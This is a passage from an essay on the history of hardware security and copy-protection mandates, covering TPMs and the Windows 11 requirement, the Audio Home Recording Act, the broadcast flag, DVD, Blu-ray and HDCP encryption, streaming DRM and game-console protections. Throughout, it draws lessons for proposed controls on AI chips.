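The alliance reorganised itself in 2003 as the Trusted Computing Group, which published version 1.2 of the TPM specification that year. Business laptops increasingly included a TPM. In July 2007 a US Defense Department policy on encrypting data on portable devices required its agencies' new computers to have a TPM of version 1.2 or later wherever the technology was available. Clipper's backers had hoped to create a similar mandate through government purchasing, but in the TPM's case manufacturers already had the product and private buyers had little reason to avoid it.

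Few buyers made much use of the TPM. Many PCs came with it switched off, and owners had to turn it on in the firmware settings. BitLocker was available only in the Enterprise and Ultimate editions of Vista. Buyers used attestation even less. It works only if someone, normally the manufacturer, has recorded or certified the identity key in each chip. Safford reported that IBM had never recorded any, "because no customers have asked for it". Thirteen years later, Stallman added a postscript to his essay saying that TPMs had been "a total failure" as a way to verify copy protection. He concluded that the existing ones were "not dangerous" and that there was no immediate reason to keep them out of computers.

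The main push for TPMs came from Microsoft's certification rules, which manufacturers must meet to sell PCs as officially compatible with Windows. From 28 July 2016, new models had to include the newer TPM 2.0 and have it switched on, with some exceptions for special orders. By then Intel and AMD could provide a TPM in their processors' firmware, so many manufacturers didn't have to buy a separate chip. Buyers were hardly aware of the rule. XDA Developers' *The Windows 11 system requirements aren’t the end of the world* later noted that TPM 2.0 had been compulsory in new computers for five years when Windows 11 appeared.

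### The Windows 11 requirement

Microsoft announced Windows 11 in June 2021, and most people learned about TPMs from its list of requirements. Microsoft's *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) said that every supported processor had an embedded TPM, and that a combination of security features had reduced malware by 60% on tested devices. Because that figure is for the features combined, it is weak evidence of how much the TPM contributed. In August, Microsoft's second *Update on Windows 11 minimum system requirements* (2021) added that security agencies in the US, Britain and Canada had advised on the new baseline. XDA Developers suggested another reason for the requirements, that Microsoft wanted people to buy new computers.

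That autumn, Lansweeper, a company that sells software for tracking office computers, surveyed millions of workplace machines and found that only about half had a TPM that met the requirement. Roughly a fifth had a TPM that didn't, and the rest had none or had it switched off.

Microsoft kept the requirement and later called it "non-negotiable", as Neowin's *Microsoft* reported. According to the same article, most consumer PCs now have a firmware TPM, and many people bought separate chips after the announcement to qualify.

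Five years after its release, Windows 11 ran on just over 70% of Windows PCs, according to Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026). StatCounter, which estimates shares from website visits, put Windows 11 at 72.78% in February 2026, up more than ten percentage points in one month (Windows Report, *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026*, 2026). By August it had fallen to 68.6%, with Windows 10 at 30.14% (DoNews, *Win11以68.6%份额居首，Win10回升至30.14%*, 2026). It's unlikely that a tenth of the world's PCs changed systems in a month, so these figures support only a rough estimate of about 70%.

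Some of the PCs still running Windows 10 have a TPM. Windows 11 also requires a fairly recent processor, which excludes some PCs with TPM 2.0. Other PCs could run Windows 11, but their owners haven't upgraded. In November 2025 Jeffrey Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, estimated that about 500 million PCs could run Windows 11 but had not moved to it, and that another 500 million were too old to run it. These figures are rough, and Dell has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells replacement PCs.

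Free support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. Microsoft offered consumers who enrolled one more year of security updates, and on 25 June 2026 it extended this programme to 12 October 2027, according to *Microsoft extends Windows 10 extended security updates program amid RAMpocalypse* (Bowden, 2026). *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* (Bissett, 2026) reports that a Windows 10 PC outside the programme received none of the record 966 fixes Microsoft released on 8 September 2026, two of which fixed flaws that attackers were already exploiting.

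After its first rule for manufacturers, Microsoft took more than ten years to reach about 70% of the market, even though it controls Windows and can withhold security updates from users who don't upgrade. A rule for new AI chips would probably also take years to cover most of the hardware in use, although data centres replace their equipment faster than households.

### Who holds the keys

A TPM contains or protects several keys, and they have different holders.

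| Key | Who creates it | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement key, the device's permanent identity | The TPM's maker, or the chip itself during manufacture | Restrict access to it, but not replace it and keep the maker's certificate |
| Attestation keys, used to sign reports | The TPM, on request | Create several and delete them |
| Storage keys, used to seal data | The TPM | Erase them by resetting it |
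| Disk recovery key | Windows | Choose where to keep the copy |

This arrangement leaves the owner with much more control than Clipper did. The maker certifies the identity key but does not need to keep a copy of the private half, and no master key opens every disk. Safford wrote that the owner of an IBM machine could disable the chip's sensitive functions in the firmware settings, or even unplug the chip. Most PCs still have a setting to switch the TPM off, though programs that depend on it may then stop working.

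The designers also tried to keep attestation from being used for tracking. The endorsement key identifies one particular PC, so the TPM normally signs its reports with other keys. In the original scheme, the user chose a trusted intermediary, and only that intermediary could link these keys to the device. Version 1.2 added a way for a TPM to prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is. An export regulator would instead want reports that identify the chip, since an anonymous report would not help anyone find a missing one.

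The recovery key has mattered more to investigators. Windows commonly saves a copy in the owner's Microsoft account, in case the TPM does not release the disk key. TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share slips, users retreat back to Windows 10* mentions the revelation that Microsoft would give such keys to the FBI if asked. This is in effect key escrow, although owners can keep the recovery key somewhere else. Far more people have accepted it than bought a Clipper telephone, probably because the copy also helps them when they are locked out.

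### German and Chinese objections

Foreign governments worried more about depending on American companies than about individual investigations. At the German economics ministry's 2003 conference in Berlin, Anderson imagined a US president with one button that launched missiles at China and another that turned off all its PCs, and someone in the audience asked about the button for Europe.

The German government took up the question of control again in 2012, as Microsoft prepared Windows 8 for TPM 2.0. In a position paper that August, it asked that owners keep full control of trusted-computing functions and be able to buy devices with them switched off. A year later, the newspaper *Die Zeit* published internal documents from the economics ministry, including one from early 2012 that warned that the loss of sovereignty over computers would put confidentiality and integrity at risk. The story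 appeared weeks after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA, and foreign media recast it as an official warning about a back door in Windows.

Germany's information security agency, the BSI, denied that it had warned the public against Windows 8. It said using Windows 8 with a TPM could make some users safer, particularly those who could not or did not want to manage their own security. But it also saw a loss of control over the operating system and hardware, which created new risks for the federal government and critical infrastructure. A manufacturer's mistake could leave a machine permanently unusable, and saboteurs might exploit the same mechanism.

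Microsoft replied that most people keep the default settings, so leaving the TPM off by default would make them less secure. It also said manufacturers could sell PCs with the TPM disabled to customers who wanted that, which met one of the German requests but did not address the dependence on the companies that make the chips and Windows. Nobody produced evidence of a back door.

China had restricted foreign encryption products since 1999, and in 2007 its state cryptography authority published a standard for a domestic alternative to the TPM, the Trusted Cryptography Module. The module does much the same job as a TPM but uses Chinese ciphers. This gave the authorities a root of trust under Chinese control and local chipmakers a protected market. These two motives are hard to separate because both supported the same policy.

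The Trusted Computing Group partly accommodated China. TPM 1.2 had prescribed American and international algorithms, but TPM 2.0 let manufacturers include others, including Chinese ones. China was among the countries that supported TPM 2.0 when it became an international standard in 2015. However, the choice of algorithms was enough only because each manufacturer could also hold its own keys. The United States could hardly let Chinese firms certify the AI chips that its export controls were meant to track.

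### Published weaknesses and repairs

The first well-known failure came in 2010, about eight years after the first standard chips, when the hardware specialist Christopher Tarnovsky announced that he had extracted protected data from an Infineon security chip of a kind used in TPMs. The attack took him months of laboratory work, so it mattered little to ordinary owners, but it supported Safford's statement that the chips were never meant to resist a determined person with physical access to one.

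In October 2017, researchers published a flaw that was much more serious in practice. Infineon, one of the largest makers of TPMs, had since about 2012 used faulty code that made certain keys weaker than they should have been. Several large PC makers had sold affected machines. Infineon, Microsoft and the PC makers issued updates, but owners also had to replace their weak keys, because new firmware could not strengthen existing ones. The same fault affected about 760,000 Estonian identity cards, and Estonia suspended their certificates that November until the holders updated them. Independent laboratories had certified the chips to a high standard, but the fault went unnoticed for about five years.

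In 2019 researchers reported weaknesses in Intel's firmware TPM and in a chip from STMicroelectronics, and both companies released fixes. In 2023 other researchers showed that a person with physical access to some AMD processors could defeat the firmware TPM. The fault was in the hardware, so an update could not fully remove it from processors already sold. TPMs remained in use despite these discoveries. A laptop owner who wants protection from thieves and viruses is still better off with a slightly flawed TPM than with none, but a regulator relying on the TPM to restrain the computer's owner would have more reason to worry.

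### Why it spread, and how its uses widened

A common explanation for the TPM's success is that it was cheap, it served owners first, and its contested uses went unused. The claim about price is well supported. The chip began as a cheaper smart card and, when implemented in firmware, added almost nothing to the price of a PC, whereas Clipper's buyers had to pay for a special device.

The TPM also served its owners, but this explains the lack of resistance better than it explains the spread. Disk encryption gave people no reason to reject the chip, yet most didn't use it for years. Nearly every new PC has a TPM because of Microsoft's 2016 and 2021 rules. These were easy to enforce because they applied to a limited number of manufacturers, which had to satisfy Microsoft anyway.

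The contested uses went unused for a long time, but they have started to appear. One possibility Anderson listed in 2003 was that "Cheating at computer games could be made more difficult". In 2021 Riot Games began requiring TPM 2.0 for its shooting game *Valorant* on Windows 11, along with Secure Boot, a separate feature that lets a PC start only approved system software. Activision made both compulsory for *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* in November 2025, and uses attestation through Microsoft's servers to check that players' PCs comply. A hardware identity also makes it harder for a banned player to return under a new name.

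Many players want this, since cheats spoil the game for others. But the anti-cheat system treats the PC's owner as a possible attacker, which is the kind of attestation Schoen objected to. Players can still turn the TPM off, but then they can't play. Neither game runs on Linux, partly because of the TPM requirement and partly because their anti-cheat systems depend on low-level Windows software.

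Stallman has changed his mind as well. In a second postscript, from 2022, he wrote that TPM 2.0 "really does support remote attestation" and that the threat had become "terrifyingly real". His main example, however, involves phones instead of PCs. Google lets app makers check whether a phone is running an official version of Android, so some banking apps do not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version.

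Most of Anderson's other predictions have not come true for PCs. Word documents normally open without attestation, and courts do not use TPMs to delete people's files. Games changed because the number of suitable machines grew. A publisher that required a working TPM in 2010 would have lost most of its customers, but by 2025 it could expect most serious players to have one, partly because Microsoft had already required it for Windows. Game publishers had no part in that decision and did not have to persuade anyone to buy new hardware.

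Game publishers also have a means of enforcement that export officials often lack. An online game must connect to the publisher's server every time somebody plays, so the publisher can demand a fresh report and refuse the connection. A smuggled AI chip can normally run without connecting to a server that could refuse it in this way.

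## Laws that ordered copy protection into devices

Microsoft could get a TPM into nearly every new PC because manufacturers needed its approval. The US government has tried to put protective technology into devices by law, and its four main attempts all concerned copying. Congress imposed a copy limit on digital audio recorders in 1992 and another on analogue video recorders in 1998. In 2002 a senator proposed requiring copy protection in computers and most other digital devices, but his bill failed. A regulator then wrote a copy-protection rule for digital televisions, which a court struck down in 2005, eight weeks before it would have taken effect.

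### The bargain behind the Audio Home Recording Act

When someone copies a cassette and then copies the copy, the sound gets worse each time. Digital audio tape (DAT), which electronics companies developed in the 1980s, removed this limit, and record companies feared that near-perfect copies would replace sales. In 1987, a congressman introduced a bill that would have required, for one year, that every DAT machine sold in the US contain a scanner that blocked copies of prerecorded music, according to his statement in the Congressional Record (1990).

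A milder control succeeded, partly because a maker of recording devices bought a record company. CBS's opposition softened after Sony, which made DAT machines, bought CBS Records in January 1988, according to *Digital Audio Tape*, an archived encyclopaedia article. By June 1989 the record companies and manufacturers had agreed to ask Congress for a limit on copies of copies. The agreement left payment unresolved, and copyright owners sued Sony in July 1990. The parties eventually settled and supported new legislation together, according to *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc*, a law journal note by Gonzalez (2000).

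The control was called the Serial Copy Management System. When someone records a copyrighted CD onto digital tape, codes sent with the music identify it as copyrighted and as an original. The recorder makes the copy and marks it as a copy. If a second recorder later receives music from that tape, it detects the mark and does not record. The owner can still make any number of copies directly from the CD.

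The *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (U.S. Congress, 1992) required consumer digital audio recorders to include this system or an equivalent. Manufacturers and importers also had to pay a royalty of 2% of the wholesale price of each recorder, normally between $1 and $8, and 3% of the price of blank tapes and discs. In return, copyright owners gave up the right to sue manufacturers and importers for infringement over the recorders, or consumers for noncommercial copying of music. Manufacturers had been facing lawsuits, and could now sell their products legally by paying a modest, known royalty.

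The system used plain codes and no secret keys, so unlike Clipper, it did not require anyone to trust a key holder. Congress relied on penalties rather than secrecy to protect it. The Act banned devices and services whose main purpose or effect was circumvention, and courts could award damages of up to $2,500 for each device.

### A weak market for the recorders

Few people bought the machines. *Consumer Indifference Hits Digital vs. MiniDisc War*, a *Los Angeles Times* article from January 1993, surveyed shops about two new formats, Philips's Digital Compact Cassette and Sony's MiniDisc. The cassette decks cost $800 to $1,000 and the MiniDisc players $600 to $800. Customers asked questions but left without buying, and Philips's format lasted four years.

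The royalties give a rough measure of how small the market was. Songwriters and music publishers received one-third of the money, or about $355,500 for 1992 to 1994, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Distribution of the 1992, 1993, and 1994 Musical Works Funds* (1997). That implies a total of almost $1.1 million from the Act's first 26 months. If all of it had come from the maximum royalty of $8 per recorder, it would represent about 133,000 recorders. The main group of claimants represented over 264,000 songwriters and publishers, so the average share was less than $1.40. Two songwriters contested the division, and the Librarian of Congress did not issue the final order until February 1997.

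The copy limit was not the only reason DAT sold poorly to consumers. The salesman quoted in the *Los Angeles Times* complained about the price and said the sound was no better than a CD's. The negotiations may have done more damage than the control itself. *Thanks for the Memories*, a *Sound & Vision* article by a participant in those negotiations, attributes DAT's failure with consumers to the long delay. Some professionals did buy DAT machines, but the Act exempted professional models, so many of the machines sold were probably not subject to the requirement.

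### The Diamond Rio and the exemption for computers

In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable MP3 player that cost less than $200 and held about an hour of music. It had no Serial Copy Management System, and Diamond paid no royalty. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued. A district court blocked the Rio for ten days in October and then refused to block it any longer.

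The RIAA appealed and lost in June 1999. The appeals court held in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc.* (O'Scannlain, 1999) that the Act did not cover the Rio, which could copy only from a computer's hard drive. The Act covered devices that copy a "digital musical recording", which it defined as an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them. A CD fits that definition, but a hard drive does not because it also contains programs. The computer was not a recorder under the Act either, since copying music was not its primary purpose.

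The district judge had worried that this reading would make the law ineffective, because anyone could avoid the copy limit by passing music through a computer. The appeals court replied that this might be true, but that Congress seemed to have "expressly designed" the loophole. Diamond had submitted a sworn statement from a participant in the original negotiations, who said that the exclusion of computers was part of the compromise and that the computer industry would have vigorously opposed the Act without it.

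The court also found that the control would have been useless in the Rio, because MP3 files did not normally carry the copyright codes it relied on. Under the Act's technical standard, the player would even have marked such files as originals, which other recorders could then copy. The Rio already allowed less copying than the law did, because it could not transfer its songs to another device.

The exemption for computers must have seemed minor in 1992, when storing one CD on a home computer would have taken hundreds of floppy disks. Less than seven years later, compression had made music files twelve times smaller, and the computer was becoming the main way to copy music. A law for AI chips would also need to separate covered devices from exempt ones, because many graphics cards sold for games can also run AI models. The exempt devices would then become more attractive to anyone who wanted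 to avoid the control.

The record companies had meanwhile joined over 140 businesses and associations in a voluntary effort to write standards for protected music. The effort ended in 2001. The Act is still in force, and Counsel Stack's *Incorporation of copying controls* reproduces the requirement in the current US Code. But the Library of Congress's *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets* (2025) records no royalties from digital audio recorders in fiscal years 2023 and 2024. About $155,000 remained in the fund.

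### Video recorders and a named technology

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 lets copyright owners choose how to protect their works, and bans circumvention and the sale of tools for it. It does not generally tell manufacturers what to build. In her notes for a law course, *Internet Law 2006*, Seltzer (2006) quotes a clause under which products need not respond to "any particular technological measure". She points out one exception, which required analogue video recorders to comply with a system from a company called Macrovision.

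Macrovision's system added pulses, invisible to viewers, to the video signal. Recorders have a circuit, the automatic gain control, that compensates for strong and weak signals. The pulses made this circuit adjust the signal wrongly, so the copy was too dark or unstable to watch, while the original still looked normal on a television. The protection depended on how ordinary recorders happened to work, and a recorder designed with a different circuit could have made a watchable copy. Congress gave the industry 18 months, after which new recorders generally had to keep responding to the pulses.

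Film studios gained the most, because their copy protection would now work on nearly every new recorder. Macrovision gained too, since the law guaranteed that the product it sold to studios would remain effective. Manufacturers gave up little, as most of their machines already responded to the technology, and they kept the general clause that left them free to design everything else. Viewers benefited from a limit in section 1201 of the U.S. Code (2011), which lets studios and broadcasters use the technology on prerecorded tapes, pay-per-view and premium channels, but not to stop people from recording ordinary free television.

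Congress wrote the requirement narrowly, for particular tape formats, which made it clear but also limited how long it would be useful. According to PolicyRisk, a legal reference site, the definitions depend on how the industry understood those formats when the law passed. Viewers then moved to DVDs and digital recorders, which the rule for analogue cassettes did not cover. Funai of Japan, the last major manufacturer of video cassette recorders, stopped making them in 2016. The provision remains in the Code but applies to almost no new machines.

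### The Hollings bill

Senator Fritz Hollings, chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a far wider mandate on 21 March 2002. *Two Views of Copyright Protection* (Long, 2002) explains his argument that people were slow to buy broadband and digital televisions because there was too little to watch. The bill (U.S. Senate, 2002) stated that piracy made copyright owners reluctant to release their work in digital form, and that private agreements on protection were inadequate because they did not stop companies from making devices without it.

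The bill gave device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups 12 months to agree on a security standard. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, would then make the standard compulsory. If the groups failed to agree, the FCC would choose one itself. According to a conference slide, USENIX's *S. 2048*, the requirement would apply to general-purpose computers and probably make open-source media players illegal. Anyone may modify an open-source program, so it is hard to stop users from removing a control built into it.

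Film and record companies supported the bill, while the software and computer industries opposed it. *Text of Sen. Hollings' revised SSSCA, now called the CBDTPA* (McCullagh, 2002) collects statements from trade associations on both sides. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2002) objected that manufacturers could no longer improve their products "without first getting the written approval of the FCC". It also predicted that the standards would work badly and do nothing to stop illegal copying.

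Patrick Leahy, who had criticised Clipper eight years earlier and now chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said he could "not support" the bill, according to MDWiki's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*. The bill went no further, and the Congressional Record's index entry for it lists only its introduction, with no later debate or vote.

Leahy's opposition might have been enough to stop the bill, so its failure cannot be credited to the technology industry alone. But the industry had less reason to resist in 1992, when manufacturers of audio recorders accepted a control to end their legal troubles and computer companies stayed out of the fight because the Act exempted them. Hollings offered computer companies a year to help write the standard and the hope that more films online would increase demand for their products. They already sold plenty of computers without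 a government standard, and the bill would have given the FCC control over part of their designs.

### The broadcast flag

The FCC tried a smaller version of the same idea in November 2003 with a rule on the "broadcast flag", a digital code that a television station could choose to include in its signal. Receivers made on or after 1 July 2005 would have to recognise the code and prevent viewers from redistributing the programme, for example over the internet. According to Converge Digest, the rule did not cover computers and DVD players without a digital tuner. This avoided much of the fight over general-purpose computers. But the broadcasts remained unencrypted, so the millions of receivers sold before the deadline could ignore the flag.

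Mondaq's *Court Refuses to Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* traces the broadcast flag plan to a private-sector technical group. Film companies had said they might withhold high-definition programmes from broadcast television unless they were protected. Some technology companies disputed the need for the rule, but others stood to gain from it. In August 2004 the FCC approved 13 technologies for protecting flagged programmes, including products from Microsoft, Sony and TiVo.

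Nine library and consumer organisations, led by the American Library Association, challenged the rule in court. On 6 May 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. unanimously ruled for them in *American Library Association v. FCC*. The judges considered whether Congress had given the FCC the power to require the flag, not whether the flag was a good idea. The agency had cited no specific provision that gave it that power.

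The FCC argued that it had broad discretion over equipment used for radio and wire transmissions. The court answered that the broadcast flag affected a receiver only after the transmission was complete, when the FCC's authority no longer applied. *Broadcast Flag Order vacated* (Solomon, 2005) quotes the judges' statement that an agency does not acquire complete power over a subject "simply because Congress has endowed it with some authority" in that area. The judges added that the FCC had never claimed such broad power in seven decades. The Commerce Department could face a similar challenge if it used its general export powers to require a control inside AI chips.

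After the ruling, companies that had prepared for the July deadline no longer had a requirement to meet. Supporters promised to ask Congress for the missing authority, according to the Cato Institute's *Broadcast Flag Burning*, a commentary that opposed the rule. Congress never granted it. The rule remained in the regulations without legal effect until the FCC (2011) deleted it on 9 September 2011, along with other obsolete regulations.

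By then, full-power stations in the US had completed their switch to digital broadcasting, in June 2009, with no flag requirement in force. The flag and the Hollings bill had both rested on the prediction that digital television would struggle without compulsory protection. The transition did not depend on the rule, though studios might have released more programmes, or released them sooner, if it had survived.

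## Copy protection imposed by licence: DVD, HDCP, Blu-ray and game consoles

The broadcast flag needed a regulator because anyone could build a receiver for an unencrypted signal. Studios could encrypt films on disc, however, so a manufacturer needed secret keys before its player could show them. The companies that controlled the keys released them only under licence, and could set almost any hardware requirement as a condition. Copy protection therefore spread to nearly every disc player and television, although no law required it there. Some of these controls failed within months, while those on one game console lasted more than twelve years.

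### A contract in place of a law

DVDs use an encryption scheme called the Content Scramble System (CSS). Its licensor, the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), describes it as a joint effort of the consumer electronics, computer and film industries. Companies that make discs, chips, players or computer drives must sign a licence. According to DVD CCA, a company needs a licence even to receive a chip that can decrypt CSS. This resembles an export control, because the supplier of a sensitive chip may sell it only to approved buyers.

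Manufacturers accepted rules about the rest of the player in return for the keys. The player had to block discs sold for another region and add Macrovision's copy protection to its analogue output. Neither rule helped buyers, who wanted DVD players for the picture and the convenience. Unprotected discs could have provided both equally well, but the big studios did not offer them. A manufacturer that refused to sign the licence could not legally sell a machine that played the studios' films, so practically all manufacturers signed.

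The licensor also enforced the contract in court. Kaleidescape, a licensee, sold expensive home servers that stored encrypted copies of a customer's DVDs. A trial judge ruled for Kaleidescape, but a California appeals court reversed in August 2009. The licensor's lawyer, quoted in DVD CCA's *News Archive*, said Kaleidescape had agreed to a contract "that mandated certain requirements with which devices must conform". The same month, a federal judge stopped RealNetworks, another licensee, from selling a program that saved encrypted copies of DVDs to a PC.

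### DVD: one key for a whole brand

A CSS player key belonged to a manufacturer rather than to a single machine. Each disc had its own disc key, which the disc maker encrypted about 400 times, once for each player key. A player used its manufacturer's key to recover the disc key and then decrypted the film.

In principle, the licensor could have revoked a compromised player key by leaving it off future discs. But every machine with that key would then have stopped playing new films, and nearly all of the owners would have been honest customers. For a large brand, that could have meant millions of players.

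The first DVD players went on sale in Japan in November 1996. Harvard's *Informal DeCSS History Timeline* dates the first public mention that CSS had been broken to 22 September 1999, less than three years later. Revocation could not have fixed the problem, because the cipher was weak. Its keys were only 40 bits long, and few outside experts had examined it because the designers had kept it secret.

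The licensor turned to the courts instead. That December it told 93 people that it would seek an order against them, and it was in court two days later, according to Stanford's *DeCSS Background and Timeline*. Its trade-secret claim eventually failed in California because CSS was no longer secret. The studios had more success under the DMCA, and in 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered a magazine to stop publishing a program that decrypted DVDs. The program remained easy to find, but US DVD sales kept growing until the mid-2000s.

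### Blu-ray: a separate key for each player

The designers of the next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), tried to make revocation practical. AACS protects Blu-ray discs and also protected HD DVD, a rival format that soon disappeared. Both formats went on sale in 2006. Eight companies, including Intel, Microsoft, Sony and Disney, founded the licensing body, AACS LA.

AACS can give every player its own set of keys. A simplified version with eight players shows how this works.

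1. The licensor creates a key for all eight players, one for each half (players 1–4 and 5–8), one for each pair, and one for each single player.
2. Each player receives the keys of the four groups it belongs to. Player 3, for example, has its own key and the keys for players 3–4, players 1–4 and all eight.
3. While every player is trusted, the disc maker encrypts the disc key once, with the key that all eight have.
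4. If someone extracts the keys from player 3, new discs use the keys for players 5–8, for players 1–2 and for player 4. Every player except player 3 can still recover the disc key.

Revoking one player out of N takes about log₂ N encrypted copies of the disc key. Eight players need 3 copies and a billion need about 30, which easily fit on a disc. AACS uses a more efficient version of the same idea. It can also help the licensor work out which player leaked a key, although *AACS*, an article from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), described a slow start in using this feature.

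The first report that AACS had failed came in late December 2006, within a year of the first discs. In an early discussion under *AACS Cracked?* (Schneier, 2006), one reader asked whether revocation would stop owners from playing new discs until they updated their players, and how this could be a sensible business model. More keys became public in January and February 2007. The leaks came from PC disc-playing software, and revocation affected everyone who used that software.

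The repair took months. Manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice before the licensor blacklisted their keys (Princeton CITP, *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, 2007). They also had to restructure their software, because new keys would not have been safe in the old version. Studios reportedly postponed some discs while they waited (Princeton CITP, *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated*). WinDVD's makers released an update in April and warned that "AACS-protected HD DVD and BD playback" would stop working without it (notice quoted in the forum post *First AACS Blu-Ray/HD-DVD Key Revoked*). AACS LA described the process as "a straightforward online update".

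In May, customers who had obtained new discs a few days early confirmed that the revocation had worked and the leaked keys did not open them. But on 17 May an Antiguan company began selling software that copied the new discs. It had apparently kept a key from another player in reserve until the licensor revoked the others. The licensor could revoke that key too, but only after another wait.

Revoking a physical player would have been harder on its owner, since many early players had no internet connection. Attackers had less reason to target these machines because software was easier to break into. A reader commenting on Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) guessed that compromising the first hardware player of a given model would cost at least a hundred times as much as compromising a program. That guess fits the early failures.

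### HDCP: separate keys from one master key

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel introduced in 2000, protects video on the cable between a player and a screen. It encrypts the video and lets each device check that the other has a licence, as Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains. Televisions, monitors, players and graphics cards all need keys, according to *Leaked HDCP key is real* (Mason, 2010). Even a monitor maker that has nothing to do with discs needs a licence, because otherwise its customers could not watch some films.

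Each HDCP device has its own keys, but in the original version an Intel subsidiary calculated all of them from one secret master key. This let any two devices recognise each other without contacting a server. The licensor could revoke individual devices by adding their identities to a list distributed with new films.

On 13 September 2010, an anonymous user posted what appeared to be the HDCP master key online. Intel confirmed within days that it was genuine. CBS News' *Intel* quotes a spokesman as saying, "We can use it to generate valid device keys". The revocation list was little use against this, because newly made keys could have identities that were not on it. Replacing the master key would have cut off every HDCP device already sold.

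Intel left the old version in service. According to TechSpot, Intel cited the large installed base and the several hundred licensees that would continue to use HDCP, and said it could take legal action against any circumvention device. According to an analysis quoted in *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010), there would be less immediate piracy than after the DVD failure, because HDCP needed special hardware that a free program could not easily replace. The main threat was therefore a manufacturer willing to sell illegal equipment, but rights holders could sue the manufacturer or customs officers could stop the equipment.

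Intel had already published a redesigned version that did not depend on the old master key, and studios later required it for films in 4K, the successor to high definition. Some early 4K televisions lacked the new version, so their owners could not watch protected 4K films on them.

### Streaming: a worse picture instead of no picture

Streaming services such as Netflix use protection systems from Google, Microsoft and Apple. Google's Widevine sorts devices into security levels. At the highest, L1, the device decrypts and processes video inside an enclave. At the lowest, L3, it does this in ordinary software, and services commonly limit the video to standard definition. Microsoft's PlayReady has a similar hardware-backed level.

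Because a player regularly asks the service for keys, the service can respond to a failure without waiting for new discs. It can refuse a compromised device or send it a lower-quality picture, which harms honest owners less than losing playback altogether. Adding the higher level after a sale can be awkward. When the phone maker OnePlus offered it for two models in 2018, owners had to send in their phones because OnePlus could not install the keys remotely.

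In January 2019 a researcher reported breaking Widevine's software level, and in 2021 another reported a failure of the hardware level on certain phones. 4K copies of Netflix programmes had been circulating since 2015. Someone copying a programme needs only one weak point between the service and the screen, such as a device, a cable or an employee.

| System | Introduced | Key holder | First public failure | Could the owners renew it? | What they did next |
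|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (CSS) | 1996 | DVD CCA, from December 1999 | September 1999 | Not in practice | Sued distributors of the software |
| HDCP, original version | 2000 | Intel subsidiary | Design weaknesses published 2001; master key public 2010 | Single devices only | Kept it in use and required a new version for 4K |
| Blu-ray and HD DVD (AACS) | 2006 | AACS LA | December 2006 | Yes, through new discs and player updates | Revoked keys, repeatedly |
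| Streaming (Widevine L1) | Early 2010s | Google | 2021, on certain phones | Yes, through the service | Repaired devices or limited picture quality |

After AACS, PCs needed an enclave to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, and newer PCs could not play them once Intel removed the enclave.

### Game consoles

Console makers have more control than any of these licensors. Microsoft, Nintendo and Sony each design a console, hold the keys that sign its games and run its online service. The console starts only software with a valid signature. Buyers accept this restriction partly because consoles are cheap for their performance, as the makers earn much of their money from games.

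| Console | On sale | First major public failure | Time it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2006 | Under a year |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 2010 | Just over 3 years |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | December 2015 | About 2 years |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | Over 12 years |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022, older firmware | About 2 years |
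| Xbox Series X and S | November 2020 | None known by March 2026 | Over 5 years |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026, partial | 16 months |

The Xbox One is the best evidence that a hardware control can hold for years against the owner. Microsoft assumed that owners would physically attack their own machines, a kind of attack that the TPM's designers had not tried to resist. Security engineer Tony Chen gave a public talk about the design in 2019, according to Pure Xbox (2026). The PlayStation 4 went on sale the same month as the Xbox One, with a processor from the same supplier, AMD, but its protection lasted about two years. This suggests that security design matters a great deal.

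Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented a hack of the Xbox One at a conference in March 2026. No update can fix the flaw, but the hack works only on the original 2013 model and is too complex for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. 3DTested (2026) reported that the console's successors had not suffered a comparable hack at that time. A more limited software hack in 2024 had not let people play copied games.

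Weak demand for hacks may also have helped. From 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, so hobbyists had less reason to break in, and many Xbox games were also available on PCs. Someone who defeats a console's protection saves perhaps a few hundred dollars on games, whereas a data-centre GPU sells for tens of thousands, so a smuggler could justify much more effort per device.

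The original Nintendo Switch had a flaw in the fixed circuitry of its processor, Nvidia's Tegra X1. *Nintendo's Switch can be hacked to run custom apps and games* (Warren) described the flaw's discovery in 2018 as "a nightmare scenario for Nintendo". New consoles soon had a corrected chip, but because the flaw was in the circuitry, Nintendo could not repair the millions it had already sold.

In April 2010, Sony responded to an early PlayStation 3 failure by removing a feature that let owners install Linux, which affected customers who had done nothing wrong. Those who refused the update kept the feature but lost access to online play. Sony later settled a class action over the change. Fortune (2025) reported in May that Nintendo had gone further, updating its user agreement to claim the right to disable modified consoles remotely.

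Sony's position worsened in 2026. Around New Year, keys from the PlayStation 5's fixed startup code reportedly leaked. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* noted that the leak would not immediately lead to modified consoles, but that Sony could not fix the affected chips with an update. In late September, TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported a much broader failure that also affected the latest games. Harper's *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (2026) reported that hackers then defeated new firmware almost as fast as Sony issued it.

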